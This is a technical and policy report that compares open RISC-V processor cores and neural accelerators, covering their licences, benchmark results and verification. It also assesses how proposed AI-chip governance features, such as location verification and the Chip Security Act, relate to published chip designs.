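# Open RISC-V Cores and Neural Accelerators: How Much a Published Chip Design Gives a Builder

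## Open chip designs and proposed governance features

An open chip design is a design for a processor or other circuit that its makers publish for free, under a licence that lets others change and manufacture it. Universities, companies and non-profit groups have published many of them since the early 2010s. Some are cores, which are processor designs that run ordinary programs, such as Rocket and BOOM from the University of California, Berkeley, and CVA6, which began at ETH Zurich. Others are accelerators, which are circuits for one kind of work, in this report the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The usual examples are Nvidia's NVDLA, Berkeley's Gemmini and the University of Washington's VTA.

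Over roughly the same years, researchers and legislators have proposed that AI chips include governance features, which are functions that let someone check or enforce a rule about a chip's use. People who write such rules take an interest in open hardware because a published design need not include these features. How much this matters depends on how close a free download gets a builder to a working chip.

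### From instruction set to finished chip

Take Rocket and one of the simplest things it does, which is to add two numbers.

A processor design starts with an instruction set, the list of commands the processor understands. Rocket uses one named RISC-V. Its "add" command is a 32-bit pattern that identifies two registers (small storage slots inside the core) to read and a third to receive the sum. The instruction set specifies the result of each command but not the circuit that produces it, so nobody can manufacture a chip from the instruction set alone.

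Rocket's designers turned the RISC-V instruction set into a circuit by writing register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what a circuit stores and computes on each clock cycle. They split the work on each instruction into five steps, so five instructions can be in progress at once. An addition normally spends one cycle in each step. BOOM, another core built for the same instruction set, runs instructions out of their written order when that saves time. Engineers can run RTL in a simulator or load it onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA gives them a working copy of the core without manufacturing a new chip, but it runs much more slowly than a purpose-made chip.

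Turning the RTL into a chip takes several more steps. A synthesis program translates it into a list of logic gates and the connections between them, using a library of gates specific to one manufacturing process at one factory. A second program positions the gates and routes the wires, and engineers then check that each signal arrives before the next clock tick. The result is the layout, a file of geometric shapes, usually in a format called GDSII, from which the factory makes the chip. Sending this file to the factory is called tape-out. Making masks from the layout and printing wafers with them takes months, and the finished dies still need cutting, packaging and testing. A chip built around Rocket also needs memory, connections and input/output circuits, and the whole assembly is called a system-on-chip.

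Open projects usually publish the RTL, some tests, and scripts for simulators and FPGAs. They publish layouts much less often, because a layout contains the factory's gate library and follows its design rules, which most factories share only under confidentiality agreements. (A few older processes, such as SkyWater's 130-nanometre one, are open.) A layout also fits only the process it was drawn for, so a builder using a different factory would have to start again from the RTL anyway. Someone who downloads Rocket gets the processor's logic but still has to do everything from synthesis onwards.

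### An open instruction set and an open core

RISC-V is a standard that anyone may implement without a licence fee, and a company that does so can keep its RTL secret. Many RISC-V chips are closed, though people often call RISC-V "open source" and conclude that the chips are open too.

A core can use the RISC-V instruction set without its design being open. Krste Asanović and his students Andrew Waterman and Yunsup Lee started RISC-V at Berkeley in 2010 and published the first manual in May 2011. RISC-V International, a Swiss-based association, now manages it. According to the association's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Nvidia announced in 2016 that it would move the small control cores inside its graphics processors, which handle jobs such as power management and security, to RISC-V. It shipped a billion of them in 2024. Nvidia owns the designs of those cores, and nobody outside the company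 can download them. The report also includes a forecast that RISC-V's market penetration will rise from 2.5% in 2021 to 33.7% by 2031. That forecast covers every core that uses the instruction set, whoever owns it, so it doesn't show how many open cores are in use.

According to RISC-V International, companies came to prefer paying vendors for already verified cores between 2015 and 2019, because verification (showing that RTL does what its specification requires) was "a significant barrier to entry". Asanović, Waterman and Lee had founded SiFive to make custom chips for customers, but this proved far harder than they expected, and the company turned to selling core designs instead. RISC-V International promotes RISC-V, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

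### Languages and licences

The designs come in two main forms. Berkeley's are generators, written in Chisel, a hardware language built on the programming language Scala. Running a Chisel program produces RTL, and the settings determine how many cores the design has, how much cache memory it has, and whether it includes a unit for fractional numbers. CVA6 uses SystemVerilog, the chip industry's standard language, in which engineers describe the registers and logic directly. A SystemVerilog design can also have adjustable parameters, but it stays much closer to one fixed circuit.

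A speed measurement or a clean test run for "Rocket" applies to only one configuration of Rocket, and different settings produce a different circuit that perhaps nobody has tested. Generators also put off some commercial teams, because the RTL they output is hard to read and most chip engineers trained on SystemVerilog or its predecessor, Verilog.

Four licences cover most of the field, and all four are permissive.

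- BSD, which Berkeley uses, allows anyone to use, change, manufacture and sell the design so long as the copyright notice stays with it.
- Apache 2.0 allows the same and adds an express patent licence from each contributor. Anyone who brings a patent suit over the work loses that patent licence.
- Solderpad, the licence of CVA6, adapts Apache 2.0 to hardware. It extends the permission to rights that a software licence would overlook, such as the protection some countries give to chip layouts.
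- Mulan, a Chinese licence with Chinese and English texts, gives similar permissions and includes a patent licence. XiangShan, a fast core from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses it.

NVDLA is an exception because Nvidia wrote its licence. Under any of the four licences, a company may alter a design and sell the chip without publishing anything. It may also remove any function it does not want. The licences give it no rights to anything the contributors never owned, such as a factory's gate library or patents held by others.

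### The features that researchers have proposed

Location verification is the best developed of the proposed features. In the "ping" version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. For example, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip must sign with a secret key stored inside it, because otherwise the server could not tell which machine had answered.

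Usage licences go further. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a form it calls offline licensing, in which a chip uses up its licence as it computes and slows down or switches off once it has done the authorised amount of work.

Attestation is a statement that a chip signs about its own condition, typically about which software it has loaded, so that a remote party can check it. It depends on a root of trust, the small part of a system that checks everything else at start-up and holds the secret keys. OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust. CNAS points out that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the functions attestation needs, and that Google uses it to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions do not usually have to withstand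 a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and a governance feature might have to.

To report training compute, the hardware would produce trustworthy totals of the computation used to train a model, which a developer could show to a regulator without handing over code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) pairs this reporting with checks on how many accelerators share fast connections, because that number helps to test a claim about the size of a training run. The same mechanism could also cap the number of connected accelerators.

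Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious of these ideas. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor that all its data must pass through. That processor could enforce whatever rules its firmware contained, and it would accept new firmware only with signatures from an agreed number of parties. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the keys and permanently disable the accelerator. The secure processor would be fully open source so that rival states could each inspect it, so in this case open hardware would support governance. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expected the work to require several years of research and were unsure how much security was achievable.

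### What is law, what is a bill, and what is neither

As of early December 2026, US law requires none of these features. The export controls on AI chips, in force since October 2022, govern who may receive a chip but don't require it to contain any particular feature. Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it set no requirements for their chips, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

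Location verification is the only one of these features with a bill behind it, the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a lay reading of the text, notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 and that negotiators were considering the bill for the annual defence act, with final wording due in December. By July the Senate's draft was set to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Momentum grew in November after a spy scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, and Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted the Speaker of the House on a "developing consensus" for limits. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott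 Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. The Chip Security Act had not passed by then, but it may well pass.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the proposal offered in June for the House defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", a way to verify that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden destination. Qualifying mechanisms would include pings from a trusted server, periodic on-site audits, or a statement from a reliable American company that all its chips are accounted for. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, and the rules would not apply to chips inside the United States. If Congress passed this version, the first round of rules might not add any circuitry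 to chips. Stronger mechanisms could follow, but Rehman estimates that they might not arrive until four years after enactment.

People still disagree about whether the ping method is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from a Georgetown University research centre, is a better guide. It found that pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help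 enforcement, but it also found serious shortcomings that the debate had largely overlooked.

Three other bills are often mentioned with this one, and none of them requires a chip feature. As Reuters describes them, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip exports, the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Remote Access Security Act is about Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. None of the four bills includes usage licences, compute reporting by the chip itself or flexHEGs, which all remain proposals. Attestation is a commercial feature that manufacturers include for their own reasons.

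Almost all of these proposals are limited to AI accelerators. The Senate bill as introduced, in the text on the federal site GovInfo, covers only chips in the export-control classes for advanced AI chips and the computers built around them. Huizenga's version also excludes central processing units, network switches and anything not meant for a data centre. Rocket, BOOM and CVA6 are central processing units, so a chip that held only one of them would not be covered. An open accelerator would be covered only as part of an exported data-centre chip in, or close to, one of the listed classes. The research proposals are slightly broader, and O'Gara and colleagues would consider putting functions into network cards and switches, but they too focus on AI data centres.

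### What to ask of a published design

An analyst who hears that an open design could sidestep such a rule should first ask whether anyone has made a chip from it, and whether the chip worked. A run on an FPGA is weaker evidence than a research tape-out, which is weaker evidence than a product that ships in volume. The analyst should then ask who tested the RTL, by what method, in which configuration, and what bugs they found. The analyst also needs a measured speed and a comparison, because a core that runs Linux may still be useless for training a large model. Finally, the analyst has to find out what the download omits, such as memory interfaces or the software needed to use an accelerator, and who could supply the missing parts. For some designs that may be a university group with a modest grant, and for others only a large company or a state.

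## Comparing the open processor cores

Rocket, BOOM, CVA6, XuanTie C910 and XiangShan are all 64-bit RISC-V cores that can run Linux. They differ mostly in how many instructions they work on at once, which explains much of the difference in their speed, size and power use.

### In-order, superscalar and out-of-order execution

Suppose a program has three instructions in a row. The first loads a number from memory, the second adds that number to a running total, and the third multiplies two other numbers already in registers.

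Rocket is an in-order core, which means it starts instructions in the order they appear in the program. It starts at most one per clock cycle. If a program loads a number, adds something to it, and then does an unrelated multiplication, the addition has to wait for the number, which can take a hundred cycles or more to arrive from main memory. The multiplication has to wait behind the addition, although it doesn't use the result of either earlier instruction. CVA6 is also in-order, but it has six pipeline stages to Rocket's five. The extra stage, at the front, works out the address of the next instruction.

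A superscalar core can start several instructions in the same cycle. CVA6S, a 2024 version of CVA6, has a second arithmetic unit and a second decoder, so it can start two neighbouring instructions together. In *Ramping Up Open-Source RISC-V Cores*, Fu, Tedeschi and colleagues (2025) gave it better branch prediction and a working floating-point unit, and named the result CVA6S+. Both versions still run instructions in order, so the slow load in the example would delay them too.

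BOOM, the C910 and XiangShan are superscalar and out-of-order. They read well ahead in the program, put the instructions in queues, and start each one as soon as its inputs are ready, so a multiplication can finish while an earlier load is still under way. These cores need extra circuits to keep the results correct. Register renaming gives each new result its own storage slot, so an instruction that runs early cannot overwrite a value that another one still needs. A reorder buffer holds the finished instructions and makes their results final in the program's order. The C910's buffer has 64 entries of up to three instructions each, so it can hold up to 192 instructions, while CVA6 keeps track of eight.

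A core that reads ahead also has to predict which way each branch will go, and programs branch every few instructions. After a wrong prediction, it discards the work done since the branch and restarts from there. The penalty is 12 cycles on BOOM, according to *A Comparative Survey of Open-Source Application-Class RISC-V Processor Implementations* (Dörflinger, Albers and colleagues, 2021). It is 16 cycles on Kunminghu, XiangShan's server-class design, according to its designers' conference slides, *XiangShan* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Out-of-order cores therefore use a lot of circuitry for prediction. The C910 keeps a table of about 32,000 entries on past branches, compared with 128 in the basic CVA6.

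### Who makes the cores, and which chips contain them

| Core | Origin and maintainer | Execution | Stages | Language | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | UC Berkeley; now hosted by the CHIPS Alliance | In-order, one instruction per cycle | 5 | Chisel | EOS14, Raven-3, chips with SiFive's U54 |
| BOOM | UC Berkeley | Out-of-order, adjustable width | 10 | Chisel | BROOM |
| CVA6 | ETH Zurich; now the OpenHW Group | In-order, one per cycle (two in CVA6S) | 6 | SystemVerilog | Six by 2021, later Headsail |
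| XuanTie C910 | Alibaba | Out-of-order, decodes three per cycle | 12 | Verilog | Alibaba's TH1520 |
| XiangShan (Kunminghu) | Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip | Out-of-order, decodes six per cycle | 13 | Chisel, also released as Verilog | SpacemiT's V100 |

Rocket has the longest record of fabricated chips. EOS14, a dual-core chip made in an IBM 45-nanometre process, reached 1.5 GHz in 2012, and SiFive later sold a core from the same line, the U54, as a ready-made product. At the end of 2020, Dörflinger and colleagues compared seven open cores by tape-outs, code contributors, academic mentions and supported FPGA boards, and Rocket led on three of the four measures. Academic papers discussed BOOM often, but it had only one documented chip, BROOM, a 28-nanometre design built to run at up to 1 GHz. BROOM predates the third version of BOOM, which more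 than doubled the second version's benchmark scores. Researchers still often study both cores, but that is weaker evidence of activity than new chips would be.

ETH Zurich's group had taped out CVA6 six times by 2021, in 22-nanometre and 65-nanometre processes. A university consortium in Tampere, Finland, has since put it in a system-on-chip named Headsail. Industry supports the core through the OpenHW Group. Its development continues, with superscalar versions in 2024 and 2025.

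The C910 began as a closed commercial product. Dörflinger and colleagues left it out of their 2021 comparison because Alibaba had not yet published it. Alibaba has announced shipments of more than six billion XuanTie chips, according to 冀 (2026), in *聚力开源“芯”生态 国产算力谋破局*, a Chinese newspaper report on an October trade summit. That total covers the whole XuanTie family and does not show how many of the chips contain a C910.

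XiangShan is the most active of the five projects. Its designers name each generation after a lake. Nanhu, the smaller design, returned from the factory as a test chip in April 2023, and Kunminghu is the larger one, for servers. No company sells the core (McLeod, 2026, *Two Open RISC-V Projects Chart Divergent Paths to High Performance*), so its use depends on other firms building it into their own chips, which they have started to do. Bao Yungang, chief scientist of the Beijing institute, said in a November 2026 talk that two chips based on Kunminghu taped out in 2025 and five XiangShan chips followed in 2026. One large company plans to make 50,000 units of its own chip, according to 网易's report of the talk, *包云岗：AI 时代，RISC-V 真正走到了天时地利人和的节点* (2026).

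The best documented of these chips is the V100, a server processor that the Chinese company SpacemiT announced in October 2026. Six of its 46 cores are Kunminghu and the other 40 are SpacemiT's own X100, according to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026). So the open Kunminghu core has reached a commercial server chip, but it supplies a small part of the chip's computing power.

### What a fair comparison needs

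The time a core takes to run a program depends on three quantities:

time = number of instructions ÷ (IPC × clock frequency)

IPC is the number of instructions a core completes per clock cycle. A core with a high IPC and a slow clock may take as long to run a program as one with a low IPC and a fast clock. Many published scores exclude clock speed. CoreMark, a small benchmark common in this field, is usually reported as a score per megahertz, and XiangShan's team often quotes scores per gigahertz. These scores reflect how well the designers arranged the circuit, but they don't measure how fast the chip is.

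Two commercial processors show how much comparing scores per gigahertz can mislead. In jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Rate*, one engineer's own measurements, an Apple M2 core scores 5.20 at 3.5 GHz and an Intel Core i7-13700K core scores 5.56 at 5.4 GHz. The Apple core scores 44% higher per gigahertz, but the Intel core finishes the work sooner.

The choice of benchmark matters just as much. In the Tampere thesis *Performance Comparison of Academic and Commercial RISC-V Systems-on-Chip*, Stergiopoulos (2025) compared the CVA6 in Headsail with Microchip's PIC64GX, a commercial RISC-V chip. On CoreMark, the open core scored 1.98 per megahertz and the PIC64GX scored 2.34, a gap of 15%. On a program that finds the edges in an image, the open core was at least 55% slower. CoreMark fits in the cache next to the core, so it hardly tests the rest of the chip. An image program moves far more data, which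 probably explains the wider gap.

Compiler settings can change the score of the same core. The survey *RISC-V and machine learning* (2026) lists the C910 at 7.1, apparently in CoreMark per megahertz. Fu and colleagues measured 4.86 when they compiled the same programs with the same tools for every core in their test. Part of the difference could come from a compiler that uses the extra instructions Alibaba designed for the C910. The higher number may be right for a customer who uses Alibaba's tools, but it should not be compared with a Rocket score from a standard compiler.

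Caches can also distort a result. When Dörflinger and colleagues added a 512-kilobyte second-level cache, scores on the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark, a suite of full-sized programs, rose by 30% for Rocket, 40% for BOOM and 84% for CVA6. CoreMark scores for Rocket and BOOM did not improve.

Clock speeds depend on the manufacturing process, and correcting for this with a scaling factor, as people often do, can give badly wrong results. Two 65-nanometre CVA6 chips ran at 100 MHz and 200 MHz, while a 22-nanometre chip reached 1.3 GHz. No single factor for the process connects these figures, because the chips also had different purposes and their designers put different amounts of effort into speed. Even within GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process, CVA6's reported maximum clock is 738 MHz in Dörflinger and colleagues' synthesis, 952 MHz in Fu and colleagues' layout and 1.3 GHz on the chip. The two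 lower figures assume a slow batch of silicon, low voltage and a temperature of 125 °C, so comparing such a worst case with another core's best chip mostly measures the difference in assumptions.

### Three cores in one system

Fu and colleagues removed most of these problems. They placed CVA6, CVA6S+ and the C910 in the same open system-on-chip, Cheshire, and gave each core 64 kilobytes of first-level cache for instructions and 64 for data. The C910 needed changes to its connections to fit into Cheshire. They ran identical program files on all three cores and used the same tools to produce a layout of each design in GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process.

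| | CVA6 | CVA6S+ | C910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IPC | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.61 |
| CoreMark per MHz | 2.19 | 2.84 | 4.86 |
| Area, in thousands of gates | 2,282 | 2,408 | 3,992 |
| Highest clock under typical conditions, MHz | 1,083 | 1,081 | 1,543 |
| Power near top speed, mW | 70 | 94 | 215 |

The paper reports that CVA6S+ has 34.4% higher IPC than CVA6 and takes up 6% more area, while the C910 has 119.5% higher IPC and takes up 75% more area. Most of the C910's extra area is used for fetching, decoding and issuing instructions, which take up 28% of the core, compared with 6% in CVA6. The C910's integer arithmetic units take up another 6%.

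A builder with a fixed budget of silicon might ask which core does most per unit of area. Dividing the IPC gain by the area gain gives an answer relative to CVA6:

- CVA6S+: 1.344 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.27
- C910: 2.195 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 1.25

On this measure the two cores are level, and both beat the plain CVA6 by about a quarter. The smaller core seems slightly ahead, but the margin is too small to be meaningful. The average IPCs in the table imply a gain of 130% for the C910, not 119.5%, perhaps because Fu and colleagues averaged the ratios for each program. With 130%, the C910's result rises to 1.31, which puts it ahead.

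Fu and colleagues' own efficiency figures, measured in billions of operations per second per square millimetre, show a larger advantage for CVA6S+. At equal clock targets, CVA6S+ came first, the C910 second and CVA6 last. They put the average advantage of CVA6S+ at 1.65 times, apparently over CVA6, which is well above 1.27. The benchmark explains most of the difference. They measured efficiency only on whole-number matrix multiplication, where the second arithmetic unit raises the IPC of CVA6S+ by 66.5%. On a simulation of planets that relies heavily on floating-point arithmetic, CVA6S+ has an IPC of 0.35 and is slower than CVA6, the core it is based on, which reaches 0.47. The extra arithmetic unit shares a path for its results with the floating-point unit, and the two interfere with each other.

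Comparing the cores at equal clock targets also leaves out the C910's higher top speed. Its 12 short pipeline stages let it run at 1,543 MHz under typical conditions, against 1,083 MHz for CVA6. With both at their top clock speeds, the C910 completes about 3.1 times as many instructions per second as CVA6 in 1.75 times the area, or roughly 1.8 times as many per unit of area. CVA6S+ stays at 1.27 times CVA6's throughput per unit of area, because the two have almost the same top clock speed. A builder who needs speed would choose the C910, and one who needs many small, slow cores would choose CVA6S+.

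More surprisingly, above a clock target of about 500 MHz, the out-of-order C910 did more work per joule than either of the in-order cores. Engineers generally expect out-of-order cores to waste energy because they do so much bookkeeping for each useful operation. But as the in-order cores approach their top speed, the design tools replace ordinary gates with faster ones that use more power. The C910 is further below its top speed at the same clock, so it can keep the ordinary gates.

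For all these results, Fu and colleagues made a large simplification by modelling main memory as an ideal component that returns data without delay. This hardly affects CoreMark and the other small programs behind the IPC averages, because they fit in the first-level caches. It matters more for predicting server performance, because with real memory all three cores would spend part of their time waiting, which would lower their IPC on large programs. The C910 would probably lose the least, because it can execute other instructions while it waits for data. The 119.5% figure is therefore a good measure of the cores themselves but a poor guide to the performance of finished machines. The clock speeds and power figures come from layouts and simulations, because nobody manufactured these three versions.

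### Four cores on one FPGA

Dörflinger and colleagues compared an earlier group of cores: Rocket, BOOM, CVA6 and SHAKTI's C-Class, an in-order core from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. They gave each core 16 kilobytes of first-level instruction cache, 16 kilobytes of first-level data cache and branch-prediction tables of equal size, then loaded it onto the same model of FPGA board. They also synthesised the cores for GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process to estimate their clock speed and area in a custom chip.

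| | Rocket | BOOM | CVA6 | SHAKTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreMark per MHz | 2.94 | 6.25 | 2.08 | 2.84 |
| IPC on SPEC CPU 2017 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Highest clock on the FPGA, MHz | 198 | 88 | 112 | 136 |
| Highest clock at 22 nm (estimate), MHz | 813 | 943 | 738 | 685 |
| Core area at 22 nm (estimate), mm² | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Which core is faster depends on where it runs. BOOM is so large that it spreads over two regions of the FPGA, and the long connections between them limit its clock to 88 MHz. Multiplying CoreMark per megahertz by clock speed gives about 550 for BOOM and 580 for Rocket, so the simpler core is slightly faster on the FPGA. With the 22-nanometre clock speeds, the same calculation gives about 5,900 for BOOM and 2,400 for Rocket, so a team that chose the faster core on an FPGA would end up with the slower one on its chip.

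BOOM's lead over Rocket also shrinks on larger programs. Per megahertz, BOOM is 2.1 times as fast on CoreMark but only about 1.5 times as fast on SPEC, whose programs use far more memory and branch less predictably. SPEC is the better guide for anyone who wants to run a server.

CVA6's SPEC result is unreliable. Its usual framework, OpenPiton, had trouble booting Linux, so Dörflinger and colleagues ran SPEC on a version they generated with Chipyard, Berkeley's framework. Chipyard translates every memory request from CVA6 into another format, which cut the core's scores on other benchmarks by 68% to 83%. Its SPEC score of 0.18 is therefore probably well below what CVA6 can do. Its CoreMark score came from OpenPiton, so the translation did not affect it, and it is close to the 2.19 that Fu and colleagues measured four years later. SHAKTI's SPEC result has a different problem, because the core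 ran only five of the ten programs without faults.

The two studies seem to disagree on energy efficiency. In Dörflinger and colleagues' 22-nanometre estimates, BOOM was the least efficient core at 12.3 billion operations per joule, behind CVA6 at 20.2 and Rocket at 40.4. Fu and colleagues found that the C910, an out-of-order core, was more efficient than CVA6. The difference probably comes more from the particular designs than from out-of-order execution. BOOM in this configuration could issue five instructions per cycle and was 1.8 times the size of CVA6 even with small caches. The methods also differed, since Fu and colleagues simulated finished layouts while Dörflinger and colleagues relied on estimates from the synthesis tool. Fu and colleagues did not test Rocket, so these figures don't show whether the C910 would beat it too.

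### Open cores beside commercial chips

In *Reality Check for RISC-V*, Lazzeri and Cassano (2026) tested six RISC-V processors on real hardware at the Politecnico di Milano. Three were commercial products: SiFive's P550, the Orange Pi RV2 and Microchip's PIC64GX. The other three, BOOM, CVA6 and the space-industry core NOEL-V, ran on FPGAs. Lazzeri and Cassano ran CoreMark, SPEC CPU 2017 and the consumer benchmark Geekbench 6, and assessed software maturity and how well the FPGA cores resisted attack.

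The P550 was the fastest. It matched mid-range Arm cores for embedded devices but fell well behind high-end Arm and x86 processors. The FPGA versions of the open cores were "not yet ready for complex general-purpose workloads". That fairly describes what a builder gets by loading a downloaded core onto an FPGA, but it underrates the designs, because a core on an FPGA runs at perhaps a tenth of the clock speed it would reach in its own chip, judging by the figures for BOOM.

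The closest evidence of how the C910 would perform in large machines comes from the XuanTie C920, a close relative that customers cannot simply download. The Chinese company SOPHGO uses C920 cores in its Sophon server chips. *Bridging Simulation and Silicon* (2025) summarises an evaluation in which an x86 processor ran programs that used many cores four to eight times as fast as one of these chips, the 64-core SG2042.

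The next chip in the line, the SG2044, more than doubled the speed of a single core. *Monte Cimone v3* (Venieri, Manoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research cluster built with the SG2044 at the University of Bologna and compares the chip with server processors from Intel and Nvidia. With 16 cores active, it reached 46% of the Intel chip's performance and 91% of the Nvidia chip's. These percentages are adjusted for the width of each chip's vector units, the circuits that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Wide vector units are an advantage in scientific computing, so the unadjusted gap to a chip with wider ones is larger. The line has improved quickly, and its energy efficiency is now in the same range as that of x86 and Arm servers.

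### XiangShan's scores and the gap to commercial cores

XiangShan's team aims for higher performance than the other four projects, and its published scores need the most careful reading. Wang and colleagues reported in August 2024 that Kunminghu scored 44.00 on the integer part of SPEC CPU 2006 at 3 GHz, or 49.96 with compiler optimisations. These scores equal 14.7 and 16.7 points per gigahertz.

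Both scores came from simulating selected samples of each program on the RTL. The team modelled memory with a 70-nanosecond latency, which is more realistic than Fu and colleagues' ideal memory, but had to assume a 3 GHz clock because no Kunminghu chip existed. RTL simulation can count cycles accurately, but it cannot show whether a finished layout will reach the assumed clock, and its memory model may differ from the eventual machine's memory.

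Simulated scores can be higher or lower than a chip's, though people often quote them as if they were measured on a chip. In the same slides, the simulated Nanhu design scored 16.94 at 2 GHz, or 8.5 per gigahertz, while the Nanhu test chip reached about 10 per gigahertz at 2.5 GHz. The simulation and the chip may have used different versions or cache sizes, so the chip's higher score doesn't prove that the simulator underestimated performance. *Bridging Simulation and Silicon* raises the same concern about FireSim, Berkeley's FPGA-based simulator, which many studies of Rocket and BOOM rely on. It notes that earlier work had not checked whether programs perform alike on simulated and real RISC-V processors, and finds limits to how closely users can configure FireSim's models to match a chip.

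Later reports give several scores for what may be the same design. Design & Reuse's *China’s tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026) gave 16.5 points per gigahertz at a launch in Beijing, close to the 2024 figure with compiler optimisations. 虎嗅网's *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026), an industry analysis from June, gave 14.78 for an unnamed open Chinese core. In November Bao gave 15.31 and said that Kunminghu could run at 3 GHz in a 7-nanometre process. The report of his talk does not name the benchmark, though the scale fits SPEC CPU 2006. Compiler settings could explain differences this small, and a reasonable summary is about 15 points per gigahertz.

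Clock speed has a larger effect. A core that scores 15.31 points per gigahertz would score about 46 at 3 GHz, but the Kunminghu cores in SpacemiT's V100, made in a 12-nanometre process, run at up to 2.1 GHz, which gives about 32. The real score might be slightly higher, since a slower core loses fewer cycles waiting for memory. Even so, a buyer who relied on the score per gigahertz and assumed a 3 GHz clock would overestimate the V100's speed by roughly 40%.

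Several commercial cores are faster than the open Kunminghu core. 虎嗅网 reports that at least five Chinese vendors have closed RISC-V cores that score above 15 points per gigahertz, with some at 16 to 18 and clocks above 3.4 GHz. A core that reached both figures would score between 54 and 61, against 46 for Kunminghu at its best. On these numbers, Kunminghu is about 15% to 25% slower than the leading closed RISC-V cores. The comparison is rough because the vendors supply their own scores and a core with a high score per gigahertz may not have the fastest clock.

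The usual Arm comparison is with the Neoverse N2, a server core from 2021. XiangShan's designers chose it as their target, and Notebookcheck's *China's open-source RISC-V processor project pledges 2025 delivery with ambitious performance targets* put Kunminghu within 8% of its performance. That claim predates the planned release, so it also rests on projections.

The gap to today's best Arm and x86 cores is wider, but these scores can't show exactly how wide. SPEC retired its 2006 suite in 2018, and newer results for Intel, AMD and Apple processors use later suites with different programs and scales. The i7-13700K's 5.56 on SPEC CPU 2026 therefore can't be compared with Kunminghu's 44. Clock speeds give a rough idea of the gap. Even if Kunminghu did as much work per cycle as that Intel desktop core, it would be 56% as fast at 3 GHz and 39% as fast at the V100's 2.1 GHz. Server cores run at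 lower clock speeds than desktop cores, so the gap to a server chip may be smaller.

Bao said that the third version of XiangShan's Kunminghu core, already on GitHub, scores 22 points per gigahertz, and that the fifth should reach 26. If a chip achieved the third version's score, the open core would overtake the closed Chinese ones per gigahertz. The production chips he described use the second version, which scores about 15 points per gigahertz, so a builder who wants the fastest XiangShan has to accept a design with no production record.

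## Judging how well a core is verified

Besides a core's production record, builders can look at several other kinds of evidence that it works before they pay for a tape-out. This matters because nobody can patch a circuit after it is manufactured. Jia, You and colleagues note in *VSPECTOR* (2026) that the usual remedy for a bug in a finished chip is to switch off the affected feature, which often makes the chip much slower.

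### Six kinds of evidence

Many projects first announce that their core boots Linux. Booting Linux takes many millions of instructions and uses interrupts, address translation and several privilege levels, so a badly broken core will fail. But an operating system mostly repeats ordinary operations. It rarely gives the core a malformed instruction or makes two unusual events happen in the same clock cycle, so bugs in those situations can go unnoticed. SHAKTI, for instance, worked well enough to be tested on SPEC but ran only half of the programs without faults.

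Standard instruction tests, such as Berkeley's riscv-tests, are more systematic. These short programs run each instruction on chosen inputs and compare the result with a known answer. They catch a designer's misreading of the manual, but only in cases the test's writer thought of. For example, one of RISC-V's encryption instructions has a field that can hold values from 0 to 31, but the manual allows only 0 to 10. XiangShan accepted the forbidden values and carried on, according to *SimFuzz* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A test that used only permitted values would have missed this bug.

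Engineers can test a core without knowing the correct results in advance by comparing it with a reference model. They run the same program on the RTL and on a software simulator of the instruction set, such as Spike, and compare the registers and memory as it runs. Any program can then serve as a test. The method fails when the model has the same mistake as the RTL or leaves out the behaviour being tested.

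It also misses faults that leave the final result correct. In *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025), Geier, Hajipour and Reineke simulated two copies of a core running the same program on different secret data and checked whether one took longer than the other. They found timing leaks in BOOM that an attacker could use to learn something about the data, even though every result was correct.

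Random testing, or fuzzing, supplies huge numbers of programs for the comparison, and coverage measures how much of the RTL they exercise. Low coverage means these programs left part of the core untested, but high coverage doesn't prove the core correct, because a program can reach a faulty line without producing a visible error. Coverage also stops rising well short of 100%. Fuzzers reach only about 80% even on a core as modest as Rocket, according to *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

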